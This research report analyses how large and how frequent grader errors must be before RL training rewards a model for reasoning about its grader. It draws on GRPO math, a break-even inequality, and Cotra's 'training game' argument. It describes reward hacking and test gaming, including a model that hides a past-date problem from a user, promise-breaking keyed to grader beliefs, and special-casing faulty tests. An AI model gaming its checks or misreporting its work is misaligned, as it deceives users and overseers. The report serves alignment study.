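# How large and how frequent grader errors must be to favor reasoning about the grader

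## What grader-directed reasoning is and how training could reward it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try tasks, scoring its attempts, and making whatever earned a high score more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models' reasoning, mathematics and programming. The score comes from a grader, which may be a set of software tests, a program that compares an answer with a key, a second model, or a person. Graders make mistakes, and a model can earn reward from those mistakes as well as from good work.

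A model can score well by falling into habits that happen to be rewarded. It can also think about what the grader will probably check, what the grader will accept or miss, and which output would therefore score best. When this thinking determines the output, it is grader-directed reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from models that OpenAI and Anthropic had in training. The reasoning takes up text, and a wrong guess about the grader can spoil an answer that would have passed. Whether training encourages it depends on how these drawbacks compare with the extra reward the model gets from the grader's mistakes.

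### The training loop

In one round of outcome-based training, the training program draws a task from a large collection, and the model writes several attempts at it, perhaps eight. Each attempt usually starts with reasoning and ends with a finished piece of work, such as an answer or a program. The grader scores only the finished work, often giving a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A single attempt, from task to reward, is called an episode, or a "rollout" in much of the technical literature.

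The training algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose six of the eight attempts pass. The average is 0.75, so each pass has an advantage of 0.25 and each fail has an advantage of -0.75. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, with larger adjustments for attempts further from the average. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a study of the widely used algorithm of that name (GRPO). So wrongly passing all eight attempts has no effect in that round, but grader errors do affect training when they raise the rewards of some attempts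 above others.

The algorithm has one number for the whole attempt and applies it to every token (the small chunks of text that a language model writes one at a time), so the update affects the reasoning as well as the answer. Mishra and colleagues prove that under GRPO with outcome-only reward, the crucial step of a solution, the preamble and the filler all receive identical credit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the difficulty with a program that passes all its tests. The reward does not identify which design choice was essential. Similarly, *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes a failed attempt whose reasoning was mostly correct up to one wrong step, where training penalizes the correct part along with the mistake.

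If a passing attempt contains a paragraph about what the tests will probably check, the update reinforces that paragraph whether or not it contributed to the pass. Over thousands of episodes, remarks that don't affect the reward tend to appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so the updates that strengthen and weaken them roughly cancel. Remarks that raise the chance of a pass appear more often in good attempts, so training makes them more common even if nobody scores the reasoning itself.

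*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) suggests that the reasoning in training examples can affect a model's behavior even when the final answers are honest. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one. The model did so 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those solutions and fine-tuned the model on the honest ones with the instruction removed. It then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on honest solutions without changing the prompt, it cheated less. The reasoning in the honest solutions seems to explain the difference: half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The experiment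 covered only one coding setting and used fine-tuning on selected text rather than a reward, and the researchers doubt that the same mechanism explains cheating in leading models.

### How a grader goes wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the grader gives. A false positive is a reward for work the designer would have failed. For instance, some judge models approve a response containing only a colon. A false negative is a rejection of work the designer would have passed, such as when a string-matching checker rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". An episode is honestly graded when the verdict, pass or fail, matches the designer's intention. Whether a correct answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive depends on whether the designer cares about valid reasoning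 or only about answers.

Many false positives are of no use to a model. If the grader errs at random, the model has nothing to learn, because nothing in the response makes an error more likely. But if errors depend on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a missing feature, the model can learn to write responses with that property. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The training algorithm cannot distinguish these rewards from deserved ones, so it reinforces the responses that earn either.

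The effect can be large. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training against tests and answer keys. In one set of its runs, the share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run needed only 320 sampled responses. But more than half of the model's passing responses were already wrong at the start, so the runs show an exploit spreading but don't show how a model first finds one.

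### The same wrong program, reached in two ways

In a hypothetical coding task, a model must write a function that reads dates in several styles, returns them in one standard style, and reports an error for impossible dates such as 30 February. The hidden tests contain thirty ordinary dates and no impossible ones. A program that doesn't check for impossible dates can therefore pass, although the task's designer would have failed it. It may even pass more often than an honest attempt, because the check requires extra code to handle month lengths and leap years, and that code can introduce bugs. Suppose that attempts with the check pass 60% of the time and attempts without it pass 90% of the time.

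A model that simply does the task reasons about the calendar, writes the check, and passes if it has made no slip.

A model with a separately learned exploit leaves out the check for bad input. In earlier training on similar functions, attempts without that check scored slightly higher, so omitting it became routine. The model's reasoning covers only date formats, with no mention of the tests.

A model that reasons about the grader also leaves out the check, but for a different reason. It reasons that whoever wrote the hidden tests probably compared outputs only for ordinary dates, so reporting an error for impossible ones would be wasted effort.

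The model with the habit and the model that thought about the tests may submit identical programs. The grader scores only the program, so both get the same reward. The hole in the tests lets them be rewarded for omitting the check, but thinking about the tests earns nothing extra. If that thinking has any downside, the habit does better on this task. Grader errors that favor exploiting therefore need not favor reasoning about the grader. The reasoning has an advantage only where it finds holes that no existing habit exploits, for example in the tests for a very different function.

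*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar, real case. The task was to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tested only whether the output gave each example its correct label. The trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one. A model might do this because lists earned reward in the past, or because it has inferred what the checker compares, and the pass rate would be the same either way. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay that models this competition mathematically, describes an extreme case in which a model could in principle memorize a table of good actions for every training task and earn full reward without representing the idea of reward.

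To distinguish reasoning about the grader from a fixed habit, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behavior changes. A fixed habit should hardly change. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents, telling one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and telling the other copy the reverse. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a stretch of training without safety measures, broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A habit of promise-breaking would not explain how much the later checkpoint's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader.

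### Good work and the motive behind it

A model can reason about its grader without cheating. Where the grader is sound, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims at what the developer wants, as Højmark and colleagues stress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example from early in training. The model was adding a post to a business's social-media scheduling tool, in a session where nothing clearly indicated grading, and it listed what "the grader probably checks": the post should contain the discount code and the web link, and no hashtags. The user's instructions had explicitly banned hashtags. Reasoning of this sort may only help a model recheck its instructions.

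Other transcripts in the same document are more concerning. When a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, the model didn't tell the user about the problem and instead speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date. A helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, was given a test with two requirements in tension. It favored the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably could not verify the other. In the finished model, Anthropic saw no clear instances of overt reasoning like that in the early snapshots, but it interprets the early cases as a sign that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

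Reasoning about the grader can also help good work pass a bad test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding pipeline in which judge models review groups of attempts for problems with the reward. They check whether passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests and whether the hidden tests required assumptions that the task did not support. A model that correctly guesses such an assumption will pass, while an equally competent model that works only from the task description will fail.

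The reasoning also doesn't establish the model's motive. The model might treat reward as an end in itself, seek the grader's approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, or merely use the grader's likely preferences as a clue to the user's. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for a wider category that includes reasoning about oversight, and they also warn that its motive may be hard to classify. Whatever the motive, the training update depends on whether the reasoning goes with higher reward.

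### Size, frequency and three costs

How much higher depends on the size and frequency of the grader's errors. The size of an error is the extra reward an attempt gets by exploiting it, compared with the attempts alongside it. Its frequency is the share of training episodes that contain an error of that kind. In the date example, leaving out the check gains 0.3 points on average. If only one task in a hundred has a comparable error, the average gain is 0.003 points per episode, which a small reduction in reward could cancel.

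*Physics of RL* treats reasoning about reward as always well suited to reinforcement learning, but a footnote limits this to cases where the model is intelligent enough, the reward is easy enough to infer, and long reasoning is not penalized. Any of these conditions can fail in a real training run. For example, reasoning about the grader uses tokens, and those tokens reduce reward if the developer penalizes long reasoning.

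If a model almost never explores reasoning about its grader, training has almost nothing to strengthen, however much reward that reasoning would earn. For the experiments it proposes, *Physics of RL* recommends first fine-tuning models to reason about reward more often, because finding the strategy might otherwise take industrial-scale training.

In a well-built training set, most episodes are graded correctly, and in those the model can lose by being wrong about the grader. If the hidden tests do include 30 February, a model that reasoned that it could skip the check fails, while a model that wrote the check correctly passes.

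## The break-even condition: gains from errors against costs

Grader-directed reasoning earns more reward on average than plain work on the task, and so tends to become more common in training, when

f·h·g + (1 − f)·b > c + (1 − f)·m·l

The left side is what the reasoning gains in an average episode, and the right side is what it loses. The inequality was written for this report to separate gains from losses and is not a published law. Its terms may not have fixed values in a real training run.

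### The terms

Here f is the share of training episodes that contain an exploitable error. All other episodes count as honestly graded. For simplicity, this includes episodes where the grader errs at random. In an episode with an exploitable error, h is the chance that the reasoning finds it, and g is the reward gained when it does. This gain is relative to what the model would have earned without the reasoning, so it is usually smaller than the full value of a pass. In the date example, g is 0.3.

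Reasoning about the grader may also help where the grading is sound, for instance by making the model recheck its instructions. The size of that benefit is b. In its post on metagaming, OpenAI describes this broad family of reasoning as "convergently useful", which suggests that b could be positive in many kinds of training.

The token cost, c, applies in every episode, because the model has to do the thinking before it knows whether there is an error to find. It is measured in lost reward, so if the developer doesn't penalize length and the model has plenty of room to finish, a thousand extra tokens may not lower reward at all. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which motives training strengthens, similarly argues that being slow can count against a way of thinking only if it leads to lower reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats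 the cost of extra reasoning as one reason training might select against models that scheme.

Finally, m is the chance of a misfire in an honestly graded episode, and l is the reward lost to the misfire. A misfire can be a failed exploit or a wrong guess. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognizes a test of its alignment but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction.

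### Worked numbers

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a successful exploit gains 0.5 and that a misfire loses 0.5. The reasoning finds half of the exploitable errors, misfires in 5% of honestly graded episodes, costs 0.01 in tokens and has no other benefit. These values are illustrations, not estimates. Solving the inequality for f gives the break-even frequency:

f = (c + m·l − b) / (h·g + m·l − b)

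With these values, f is 0.035 divided by 0.275, or about 12.7%. About 127 of every thousand episodes would contain an exploitable error. The reasoning would find half of them and gain about 32 points of reward. It would lose 10 points to the token cost and about 22 to misfires in the other 873 episodes, so the gains and losses cancel. If only 5% of episodes had an exploitable error, the reasoning would lose about 21 points per thousand episodes. At 20%, it would gain 20.

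| Change from the starting values | Break-even f |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| The reasoning finds only one error in ten | 47% |
| Token cost of 0.001 | 9.5% |
| Benefit of 0.02 in honestly graded episodes | 5.9% |
| No misfires | 4% |
| No misfires, token cost of 0.001 | 0.4% |
| No misfires, benefit of 0.02 in honestly graded episodes | No errors needed |

In the starting case, misfires raise the threshold from 4% to 12.7%. They lose an average of 0.025 in each honestly graded episode, two and a half times the token cost. Cutting the token cost to a tenth therefore lowers the threshold only from 12.7% to 9.5%. Without misfires, the threshold is c divided by h·g, so the same cut lowers it from 4% to 0.4%.

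In the last row, the reasoning raises reward even if the grader never makes a mistake. This happens whenever b exceeds c + m·l, or just c if there are no misfires. But if the reasoning has no benefit under sound grading and its token cost exceeds h·g, it lowers reward however common the errors are.

All these figures apply to a model that reasons about the grader in every episode. A model might do so only on tasks that look promising, and then f should be the error rate on those tasks. Suppose 2% of all episodes contain an exploitable error, all within a recognizable tenth of the tasks. Then f is 20% in that tenth, well above the starting threshold, and zero elsewhere. If the model can recognize those tasks without much thought, training could favor the reasoning on them and discourage it on the rest, which an average over the whole training set would not show.

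*Physics of RL* contains a related model with fewer terms. It compares performance with and without reasoning about reward and calls the difference a skill gap. A commenter on the essay asked for an explicit cost, arguing that if reward-seeking only builds on ordinary skill at each task, training should not produce it, because improving the ordinary skill would be a better use of training.

### The argument that a few errors are enough

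An influential argument implies that the threshold is practically zero. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of tasks, with human judgments supplying much of the reward. A model "plays the training game", in her phrase, if it makes its behavior look as desirable as possible to its developers and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that would earn more reward. The alternative is straightforward honesty and obedience. Her argument has five premises:

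1. The model understands its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who grade it.
2. Those people make systematic mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, the model would probably have earned more by lying about heliocentrism than by reporting it.
3. In a training set without any opportunity to gain by dishonesty, playing the training game and being honest earn the same reward.
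4. Wherever there is such an opportunity and the model can recognize it, playing the training game earns more.
5. Developers will struggle to remove every opportunity, because the model will know important things that they do not.

So honesty can at best tie with playing the training game. If there are even "a few such situations", the best strategy is to play the training game and watch for them.

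In the inequality, this is the case where c and m are both zero. If b is also zero, the condition becomes f·h·g > 0. The two strategies tie if f is zero, and playing the training game wins even if f is one in a million. This conclusion assumes that staying on the lookout takes no effort and never leads the model astray.

If watching for grader errors has a cost c, honesty beats watching by c in every episode where the grading is sound, rather than tying with it. Watching is then worthwhile only if exploitable errors are frequent enough. With no misfires, a token cost of 0.001 and the other starting values, the break-even rate is 4 episodes in a thousand. A developer who gets the rate below that has removed enough opportunities to favor honesty, even if some remain.

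Misfires and tokens differ in how close a capable model would come to Cotra's limit. A model that judged its chances well would attempt an exploit only when it expected to gain, so misfires should become rarer as models improve. Developers could try to counter this by planting fake opportunities and punishing the model for taking them. Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 5 and keeping the other starting values gives a break-even frequency of 52%. In the *Appendices* to her argument on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra expects this kind of training to make a model more cautious. But she thinks a sufficiently knowledgeable model would find opportunities that people could not have faked, such as a software vulnerability that it can recognize only because it knows more about the hardware than they do.

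Even on that reply, a more capable model still needs some tokens to think about its grader, though it may need fewer. In Cotra's example of a training set, those tokens would reduce its reward, because her imaginary developers give more reward for solving a mathematical puzzle quickly, and a footnote explains that they could measure speed in time or computation. Cotra also allows that opportunities to hack the computers that record the reward may be quite rare, and that earning reward in more normal ways may take less time or computing. She considers such hacking more speculative than playing on human biases, which she expects to be a much more regular source of reward.

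One reader objected that a program learning to play Go gains nothing from thinking about how to hack the computer that runs the game. Such thoughts would waste computation, so programs that think only about winning within the rules should do better. The reader later disowned the comment, but it correctly describes the case where f is zero and c is not. It does not rebut Cotra's claim, which is about tasks with human graders.

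### The size of the gap

Cotra can establish which strategy scores best just by showing that playing the training game scores higher than honesty. The size of the difference may also matter for predicting what training will produce, a question discussed in the comments on her post.

One commenter argued that the gap depends on how people allocate rewards, and that a clever scheme might bring truthfulness close to the best achievable score. For example, developers could train the model only on questions whose answers the graders are extremely confident about. But the model would then get no training on topics people are unsure of.

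Cotra agreed that the problem did not seem obviously impossible and suggested more methods. Graders could have AI assistants or watch AI systems debate each other, and developers could put the same question to different versions of a model and check whether the answers agree. Her claim that the gap is big applied only to plain human feedback. She thought more careful efforts would narrow it, though some dishonest strategies would probably still do better than complete honesty. She thought training might favor honesty overall if developers combined these efforts with interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) or with "a certain type of regularization".

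This concession is important because if honesty can win while a gap remains, a few exploitable situations don't settle the outcome. It also depends on how often they arise and how much the model gains from them. Regularization means adding a term to the training objective that favors or penalizes some property of the model besides its task performance. Cotra's post gives the example of penalizing thinking time, on the grounds that a model that takes longer is more likely to be lying. This penalty increases c in the inequality.

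In another exchange, about how often errors occur, a commenter writing as Not Relevant expected a model to find reliable ways of doing what people want long before it understood its training. After that, the commenter argued, the model would face very little pressure to care about reward itself, because reward would differ from what people want only through operator error or other very rare events. Cotra disagreed because she thought that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about the reward and being slightly less than forthright, for instance by covering up small flaws in its work.

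Not Relevant implies that f is tiny, whereas Cotra's argument implies that f is close to 1 and that g may be small. When nearly every episode has an exploitable error, the reasoning has few accurately graded episodes in which to misfire, so the condition is roughly h·g > c. If the reasoning finds half of the errors and c is 0.01, g must exceed 0.02. Cotra's case would therefore hold up even without rare, large gains if small biases in favor of flattering or overconfident work were nearly universal. It would weaken considerably if most training tasks had a mechanical check with few loopholes. Neither side presented measurements in the 2022 exchange. At the time, Cotra thought that models did not yet have the creativity or the understanding of their own situation to play the training game.

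### Would training prefer honesty anyway?

Some people Cotra spoke to thought that training might settle on an honest strategy even if a dishonest one earned somewhat more reward. She responds to three versions of this view in her appendices.

The simplest version is that telling the truth is easier than lying. A liar has to keep track of both what it believes and what it presents to others, which people find taxing. Cotra accepts that if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, an effect like this could outweigh the difference, though she calls that far from certain. She doubts that it would outweigh the large gap she expects. She points out that most people are rarely in situations where lying would benefit them greatly, and that those who are, such as undercover agents, often manage to lie despite the difficulty.

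Another version compares the model to a child. Early in training, graders would catch its clumsy tricks and penalize them, and the model might keep an aversion to tricks after it had become good enough to get away with them. Cotra replies that the model could pick up many other attitudes that happened to go with early success, and she doubts that even an aversion to tricks would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also rejects the comparison with an impressionable child because the model has already read a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, including papers about reinforcement learning, and might begin maximizing reward almost at once.

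The last version relies on the record of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Gradient descent has repeatedly worked better than theory suggested, so it may also produce better-behaved models than theory suggests. Cotra thinks the record is instead evidence that gradient descent is surprisingly good at producing models that get high reward, which is not reassuring in cases where good behavior isn't what gets high reward.

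Her general reply is that it would be dangerous to bet on training being powerful enough to create a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. She also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model can recognize the color red, then reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different domains would show that people can foresee the particular ways training falls short of the highest reward.

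These replies are strong when the gap is large and consistent, which is the case they address. They are weaker near the break-even point, where the reasoning earns only slightly more than honest work and Cotra's concession about nearly equal rewards applies. A modest bias toward simpler or more familiar behavior could then decide the outcome in either direction.

### Whether training finds the better strategy

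The inequality compares the rewards for different behaviors, but it does not account for whether training would find them. Cotra makes the same distinction in a note to her post. She says a model has an incentive to play the training game if doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find that behavior as a separate question, though she believes it would.

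A commenter writing as TurnTrout asked Cotra where the selection would come from if the model did not already care about reward. The commenter noted that neuroscientists know electrical stimulation of the brain can be highly rewarding, yet they do not wire up their own brains. Cotra answered that gradient descent does the selecting. Her claim was about how the model would behave, and models with many different motives could behave that way.

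However, gradient descent has to reach that behavior from wherever the model starts. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, described it as a local search, which follows a nearly continuous path from one program to another and stops at one that is only locally the best. If a model's abilities also grow gradually, its first attempts at deception should be poor, and graders could catch them. A commenter writing as dsj replied that a model might consider deception, conclude that it was not yet good enough at it, and wait. Its first real attempt could then succeed. On dsj's account, the chance of a misfire falls before the model has ever tried an exploit, so a training run might never include clumsy attempts.

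More recent work gives more weight to the possibility that a model never adopts the higher-reward strategy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accepts that the motives a developer intends will not earn the maximum when the reward is flawed, but it treats this shortfall as one factor among several. It suggests that many current models probably finish training without certain exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A model might also try an exploit early, receive a few penalties and never return to it, even though a subtler version would have earned more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion from a simple mathematical model, in which the solution that training reaches can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. A favorable balance of gains and costs therefore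 has little effect if the chance that an untrained model reasons about its grader is close to zero.

### Whether a habit earns the same reward

The inequality also compares reasoning about the grader with plain work on the task, but a separately learned exploit may already collect the reward from an error, as in the date example. Suppose 20% of episodes contain an exploitable error and such exploits already collect the reward in half of them. The reasoning then adds reward in only 10% of episodes, below the 12.7% required to break even under the starting values, even though the grader is wrong just as often as before.

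The commenter Not Relevant found Cotra's reply about small, constant manipulations "pretty convincing", but also asked whether a model would more easily learn each manipulation directly or work them out by reasoning about the reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls it highly plausible that a limited set of habits could be enough. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model could get the maximum reward with one motive suited to each. A model with largely good intentions could also have a few unintended habits that earn reward those intentions would miss.

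The essay describes another way to earn the same reward. When a model loses reward for refusing to write a special answer for a faulty test, training might make it believe that developers want special answers for such tests, rather than make it want to satisfy the grader. Its programs would then look like those of a model that had reasoned about the grader. The difference should appear once developers convince the model that they do not want special answers, because correcting its mistaken belief should end the behavior.

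## How much extra reward an error must pay

The break-even inequality compares average rewards, but training algorithms usually rescale rewards before learning from them. In the training loop described earlier, an attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average of its group. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

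Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. In the earlier group of six passes and two fails, the standard deviation is 0.43, so dividing by it changes a pass's advantage from 0.25 to 0.58 and a fail's from −0.75 to −1.73. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) trains one model on several document-reading tasks at once and uses this division to keep advantages comparable across tasks. But the division can also obscure how much the rewards within a group differed.

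### One exploit among eight attempts

Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a task are honest and earn the same reward, while the eighth exploits an error and earns an extra d. The average rises by d/8. The exploit is then 7d/8 above the average, each honest attempt is d/8 below it, and the standard deviation is √7·d/8. The exploit's advantage is

(7d/8) / (√7·d/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The d cancels, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65 whether it gained 1 point or 0.01. Each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.38 in either case.

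Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage of a 0.01 gain falls only to 2.57. The constant would not halve the advantage until the gain shrank to about 0.0003.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove the same result, with 2.47 in place of 2.65 because they define the standard deviation slightly differently. They train models to recommend films, and one version of their reward is the share of people surveyed who suggested the same film. If only one list in a group scores at all, a film suggested by one person in 40 gets the same advantage as one suggested by all 40. One run with this reward drifted out of control after about 850 steps. Another model, with list lengths controlled, trained normally, so they regard the problem as a worst case.

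Small bonuses that developers add on purpose behave the same way. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and add an adjustment of at most 0.05 for certain patterns in the reasoning. When all the answers in a group agree, only the adjustment differs, and the division scales it up to full size. Gaming such a small bonus could therefore produce strong updates.

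Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small losses too. If an exploit gains 0.01 in reward but incurs a token penalty of 0.02, and the other seven attempts tie, its advantage is −2.65. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference affects the advantages.

As a result, training can reinforce reasoning that lowers the average reward. Suppose the reasoning gains 0.01 on each of ten tasks where honest attempts tie, but fails an eleventh task that all the honest attempts pass. Its total reward falls by 0.9. But if one attempt in each group of eight uses the reasoning, its advantage is +2.65 on each of the ten tasks and -2.65 on the eleventh, for a total of about +24. Under the inequality, which counts reward, the reasoning should become rarer, but the normalized updates tend to make it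 more common.

### The same gain in a mixed group

The result is different when honest attempts vary. Suppose four attempts pass and four fail, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of the passes also gains 0.01 from an error, its advantage is 1.015, compared with 0.995 for an ordinary pass. The exploit adds only 0.02, while the difference between passing and failing is about 2. If the exploiting attempt had failed, its advantage would have been about −0.98, and training would have discouraged everything in it, including the exploit.

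The exploit's average effect of 0.02 can still add up over many groups. If passes and fails are otherwise random, the random error in that average shrinks to 0.02 after about 2,500 attempts that use the exploit. With fewer attempts, the error is larger than the effect and can easily hide it.

Honest attempts are also unlikely to tie exactly when a judge model scores them on a fine scale. If their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, dividing by that standard deviation turns a gain of 0.01 into only about 0.2. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved training with detailed but noisy rewards, where the division amplifies the noise. Leaving it out made little difference with pass/fail rewards in mathematics.

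With a pass/fail grader, a reward gain of 0.01 can only mean that an attempt becomes one percentage point more likely to pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how much weight GRPO gives such an improvement. For very large groups, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing. This is 2 when half the attempts pass and about 4.6 when 5% or 95% do.

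Groups of eight shrink that difference, because most groups at extreme pass rates contain only passes or only fails and produce no update. Bay and Yearick's figures imply weights of about 1.9 and 2.5 for groups of this size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also finds that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions, even with the division. Small gains are therefore amplified to an extreme only when rewards vary more finely than pass or fail, as with bonuses, length penalties or partial scores.

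Small errors matter most in groups where honest attempts all succeed or all fail, and such groups are common. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted 64 times each. With eight attempts per group, about 44% of the problems would produce a group that all succeeded or all failed. In their simulated training run, that share rose toward 100% as the model mastered its tasks. If real training follows the same course, small errors that had little effect at first could matter much more later, once nearly every honest attempt passes.

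### Without the division, or without unanimous groups

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize the division for giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), leaves it out. In the group of eight, the exploit's advantage is then 7d/8, which is 0.875 for a gain of 1 and 0.00875 for a gain of 0.01, so the smaller gain produces an update a hundred times weaker. In the example with eleven tasks, the advantages add up to about −0.79, so training discourages the reasoning, in line with its effect on reward.

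Dr. GRPO also weakens large gains, but by much less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantage of the only passing attempt in a group of eight nearly threefold. A developer could make up for this with a higher learning rate, but that would not restore the extra weight on small gains. A developer could also divide by a standard deviation taken over many tasks, as *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does with a running estimate. If that estimate is 0.5, a gain of 0.01 has an advantage of about 0.02 even when every other attempt in its group ties.

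*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, then samples more tasks until the batch is full. The discarded groups have identical rewards and so contribute nothing to training, but their replacements do contribute. If 44% of groups would otherwise contribute nothing, replacing them increases the number of useful groups per batch by almost 80%.

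The effect on an exploit depends on what the filter checks. DAPO's filter checks whether the answers match the key, not whether the total rewards are equal. If all eight answers are correct and one also gets an undeserved 0.01 from a style bonus, the filter removes the group and training doesn't reinforce the exploit. A filter on total reward would keep the group, and the answer with the bonus would get an advantage of 2.65.

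The filter offers no such protection when an exploit makes the checker accept a wrong answer. If a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, DAPO discards it when every attempt fails but keeps it when one attempt passes through an exploit. Every update from that task then reinforces an exploit. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO's filter for discarding most very hard and very easy tasks, which concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. A hard task with exploitable tests can look like a task of middling difficulty because some attempts pass and others fail.

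The choice of variant may matter less when an error gives a wrong answer full reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted certain kinds of answers. They mainly used DAPO, and Dr. GRPO gave similar results. This is consistent with the algebra, since the variants differ most when the gain is small, and a wrong answer that passes gains a full point.

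### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Some recipes also penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution. At the optimum, the probability of an output y is proportional to

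π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) is its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks.

Now suppose that training changes only how often the model reasons about its grader, and leaves the rest of its behavior alone. The odds of a behavior are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. At the optimum,

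new odds = starting odds × exp(net gain/β)

The net gain is the left side of the break-even inequality minus the right side. If it is negative, the odds fall under the same formula. The table assumes a starting propensity of 1 in 10,000. Its last column gives the net gain at which the model would reason about its grader in half of all episodes.

| β | Odds multiplied by, for a net gain of 0.005 | New propensity | Net gain needed to reach half |
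|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.011% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.0105% | 0.92 |

At β = 0.1, a net gain of 0.005 hardly changes anything. At β = 0.001, it makes the reasoning almost 150 times as common, though still rare, with a propensity of 1.5%. The effect is exponential, so doubling the net gain to 0.01 would raise the propensity to about 69%. Without a penalty, any positive net gain keeps making the reasoning more common as training continues, although training may stop long before the reasoning becomes common. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about very small values of β, where any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model.

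These numbers change under GRPO, which divides the reward term by the group's standard deviation. This enlarges the reward term but not a separate KL penalty, so the same β restrains the model less. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of training with noisy graders, therefore includes the same division in its reward term. With a constant standard deviation of 0.5, a net gain of 0.005 would act like one of 0.01 and bring the propensity to 69% at β = 0.001. If a recipe instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the penalty's weight varies with the difficulty of the task, so no single β describes it.

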